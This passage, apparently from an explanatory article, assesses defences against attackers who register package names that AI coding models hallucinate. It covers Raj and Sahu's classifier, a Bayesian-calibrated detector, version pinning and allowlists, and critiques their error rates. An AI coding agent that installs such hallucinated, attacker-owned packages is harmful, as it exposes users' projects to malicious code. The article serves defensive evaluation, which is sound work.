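Once a name is in the registry, a safeguard has to evaluate the package behind it. Age is an obvious signal, since an attacker who registers a name after seeing models invent it will have a new package. Blocking packages younger than a few months would stop an attacker who acts quickly, but not one who registers the name and waits, and it would also block every legitimate new project. A low download count can be a useful warning, as it was for the Softjourn engineer who noticed that a recommended package had almost no downloads. But a high count is poor evidence of safety, because mirrors and misled users add to it, as they probably did for Lanyado's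 "huggingface-cli" package.

Raj and Sahu combined a check that a package exists with a classifier that uses ten features of its name and registry entry. If the detector flags a package, a small Llama model retries the prompt, and if that fails, a larger Llama model tries it. Of 300 prompts, 186 produced no flag on the first attempt, 28 more passed on the retry, and another 14 passed with the larger model, for a total of 76%. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 prompts it received, often with the same invented names, so a model from another family might be a better backup. The retry used a higher temperature, which Spracklen and colleagues had found to increase hallucinations.

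A prompt passes whenever the detector raises no flag, even if the detector missed something, so the 76% is not a detection rate. For the classifier, Raj and Sahu report F1, which combines the share of bad packages caught with the share of flags that are correct. The scores range from 0.83 to 1.00, but each test set had only 2 to 12 hallucinated names. With two examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

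The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its log allows a rough estimate. The detector accepted 644 names and wrongly flagged at least 54 correct import names. If all the accepted names were legitimate, the false-alarm rate was at least 7.7% (54 of 698). These false alarms made up at least 30% of the detector's 179 flags.

A much simpler rule matched the classifier on the same test sets. The rule flags only packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. An attacker can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu did not test packages with faked details. They also warn that their classifier would treat new legitimate packages as suspicious for months.

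*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* gives clearer error rates. Its detector assigns each flag a probability, so a company can block the most likely cases and send the others to a person. The table shows its results on 1,734 programs, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Registry check only | Registry check and package details |
|---|---|---|
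| Programs with a missing package that it flagged | 215 of 244 (88.1%) | 215 of 244 (88.1%) |
| Other programs that it flagged | 10 of 1,490 (0.7%) | 20 of 1,490 (1.3%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 95.6% | 91.5% |

These error rates are hard to explain. The correct labels came from the same kind of registry lookup that the detector performs, so the detector's lookup should have made no mistakes under the researchers' definitions.

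The share of correct flags would also be lower in normal use. The test set included many requests for niche or invented libraries, so 14% of its programs had a missing package. If only 2% did, which is closer to what Churilov found, and the error rates stayed the same, 73% of flags from the registry check would be correct, or 57% with package details included.

The package details are included to catch names that an attacker has already registered. They added ten flags, all for two real packages that were less than 180 days old and had no author listed. One already had 18 releases, so a check on the number of releases would have missed it. The researchers do not claim that either package is malicious, so the experiment has not shown that this method catches an attack.

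The detector gave these flags a probability of only 30%, which is meant to prompt a review, not block the package. That figure began as the researchers' judgement, which they treat as equivalent to 3 correct flags out of 10. After reviewers confirm s flags and reject f, it becomes

(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

If reviewers rejected the next 20 flags, the probability would fall to 10%.

None of these studies tested version pinning. A project that pins its packages records the exact version of each one, often with a hash of the file, so an attacker cannot slip a changed version into the next installation. Pinning protects only packages that someone has already chosen. If an agent adds a new package name that belongs to an attacker, the project will pin the malicious version.

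An allowlist covers new package names because the agent can install only packages that someone has approved. It blocks an attacker's package, even one that looks old or popular, unless a reviewer approves it by mistake or the attacker takes over a package already on the list. However, developers must wait for approval before they can use a package that isn't on the list. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this loss of flexibility but did not measure how many coding tasks the model could still complete with the allowlist.
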